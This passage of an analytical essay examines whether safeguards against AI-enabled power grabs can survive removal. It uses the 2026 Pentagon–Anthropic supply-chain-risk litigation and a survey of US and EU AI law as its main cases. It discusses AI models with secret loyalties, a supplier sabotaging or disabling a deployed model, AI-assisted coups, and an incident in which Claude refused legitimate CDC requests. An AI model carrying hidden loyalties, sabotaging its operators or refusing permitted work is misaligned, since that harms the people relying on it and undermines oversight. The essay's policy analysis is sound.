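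One of Forethought's replies is that some of the safeguards can't be removed by any single party. A government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, and other powerful people may resist the removal of a safeguard that gives them information or influence. Even where one leader could legally cancel a rule, a coalition might be strong enough to preserve it.

Another argument is that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. If four out of five potential usurpers were like this, safeguards that deterred all of them and nobody else would still prevent 80 per cent of attempts. Nobody knows the real proportion, and Forethought offers no data on it.

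Forethought also argues that safeguards are harder to remove if they impose little burden, since a leader then has less excuse to remove them. The US government gained such an excuse in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, but government lawyers later cited the incident repeatedly in court.

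Defenders of safeguards could add that removing one serves as a warning. If a president suddenly cancelled the rule dividing command of the army's drones, legislators and officers would have reason to act before he used the drones. But the warning helps only if the change is public and somebody still has the power to respond.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 tested how well a supplier's limits can withstand a determined government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon did not at first regard these limits as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025,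 an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, shutting it out of military work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth ordered the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon.

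Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". A Pentagon memorandum added that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. A company that could switch off an army's AI could also threaten an elected government. Supporters of safeguards can't dismiss the Pentagon's argument that a supplier's control is a risk, because Forethought regards the leaders of AI companies as the most likely source of secret loyalties.

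In this case, however, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, or see what the Pentagon asked it. By then the government was instead arguing that Anthropic might sabotage a future version. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. She also held that the law behind the designation was aimed at covert sabotage rather than open disagreement about a contract.

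Her findings also show how weak Anthropic's safeguard was. The two limits existed only in the contract, so if the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic might never have found out. Forethought's claim that a government can't remove a supplier's limits by itself is strongest for "technically enforced terms of service", which Anthropic did not have. But a supplier that kept the power to enforce its terms during operations would have the kind of control the Pentagon said it feared. Training the limits into the model before delivery would avoid this, because the supplier would not need access afterwards. The government could then test the model and decide whether to accept it.

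A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government in a parallel case under a 2018 law on federal purchasing. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a lawyer at a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, describes the reasoning. The majority looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", and held that a company could be a supply-chain risk without any hostile motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a national-security risk of the kind the law covers. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate and deceptive subversion. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor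 becomes a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

The two rulings do not strictly contradict each other. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government had told the appeals court that the designations were separate actions. Still, an AI trained to follow the law would have found federal judges disagreeing, within a month, about whether much the same conduct made a company a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged that it would probably agree to rehear it.

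Even if Anthropic wins, its limits won't bind the Pentagon. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes. At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer said the government could simply not buy the model if it didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). A supplier can therefore refuse to take part, but it can't stop the government from using another company's AI for the same purpose.

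Two of the safeguards in the table therefore conflict. Having several suppliers makes it less likely that one secret loyalty controls the whole army, but it also makes each supplier easier to replace. If five companies could do the work and each had an independent 60 per cent chance of insisting on a limit, the chance that all five would insist is about 8 per cent. A limit on what the state may do has to bind every supplier, which normally requires a law. The appeals ruling further weakens voluntary limits. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

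The dispute also weakens the reply about opportunists. Nothing in the court record suggests that the Pentagon was planning a coup; officials said they wanted freedom to fight wars without a company's permission. So a government can remove a safeguard for ordinary reasons, and a later leader may have an opportunity to seize power because the safeguard is already gone.

Publicity did not prevent the removal either. Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions on social media, and federal agencies began cutting off Claude the same day. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from 149 former judges, former military leaders, and employees of OpenAI and Google, but in April the appeals court declined to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion while it considered the case. The law behind the other designation required Hegseth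 to tell Congress what milder measures he had considered. Lin found that he sent six identical notices without that explanation, and Congress did not ask for more. Publicity did help Anthropic challenge the government in court, where it won a substantial victory six months later, but a ruler who has already deployed a loyal army could ignore such a victory.

Forethought's replies give good reason to expect that safeguards will reduce the risk, but not that any single one will hold. The safeguards hardest to remove will be those that need the consent of several institutions, take effect before the machines arrive, and leave someone outside the executive able to act when a leader breaks them.

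### What the law requires

Few of these safeguards are legal requirements in late 2026. In the United States, the strongest existing rules apply to people. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally bars the use of federal troops to enforce domestic law, and it would restrict an official who used drones in their place. But the Insurrection Act gives the president broad exceptions. Military law requires soldiers to obey lawful orders but does not excuse them for obeying an obviously criminal order. No federal statute requires AI systems to refuse such orders.

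Most American rules written specifically for government AI are easier to cancel. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Pentagon can revise it without Congress. An April 2025 White House memorandum requires civilian agencies to test high-impact AI and provide human oversight, but it exempts national security systems, and a president can revoke it. In January 2026, Hegseth moved to curb the limits that suppliers place on the use of their AI by requiring an "any lawful use" clause in the Pentagon's AI contracts.

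Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It also protects employees who report such dangers. Its definition of catastrophe includes attacks and accidents that kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause over a billion dollars in damage, but does not specifically mention a seizure of power. An employee who discovered a secret loyalty might be protected if it created one of the listed dangers.

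The European Union's AI Act has more binding rules, though it exempts AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. Since February 2025 it has banned practices such as building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. It also restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the rules for high-risk uses, including policing, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

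Since August 2025 the Act has also required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks to society. The voluntary code that helps them comply requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer could investigate secret loyalties as part of examining loss of control or cyberattacks, but the Act does not specifically require an audit for them.

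Neither American federal law nor the AI Act requires military AI to come from several suppliers or gives courts and legislatures access to the most advanced models. Developers choose whether to train their models to refuse to help with a coup. Legislators could build on rules that already exist for people. German law, for example, forbids soldiers to obey an order if doing so would be a crime. The German parliament could likewise bar the army from deploying any armed AI that had not passed independent tests of whether it refused such orders. It could also require its own approval before the army replaced a model that had passed the tests with one that had not.
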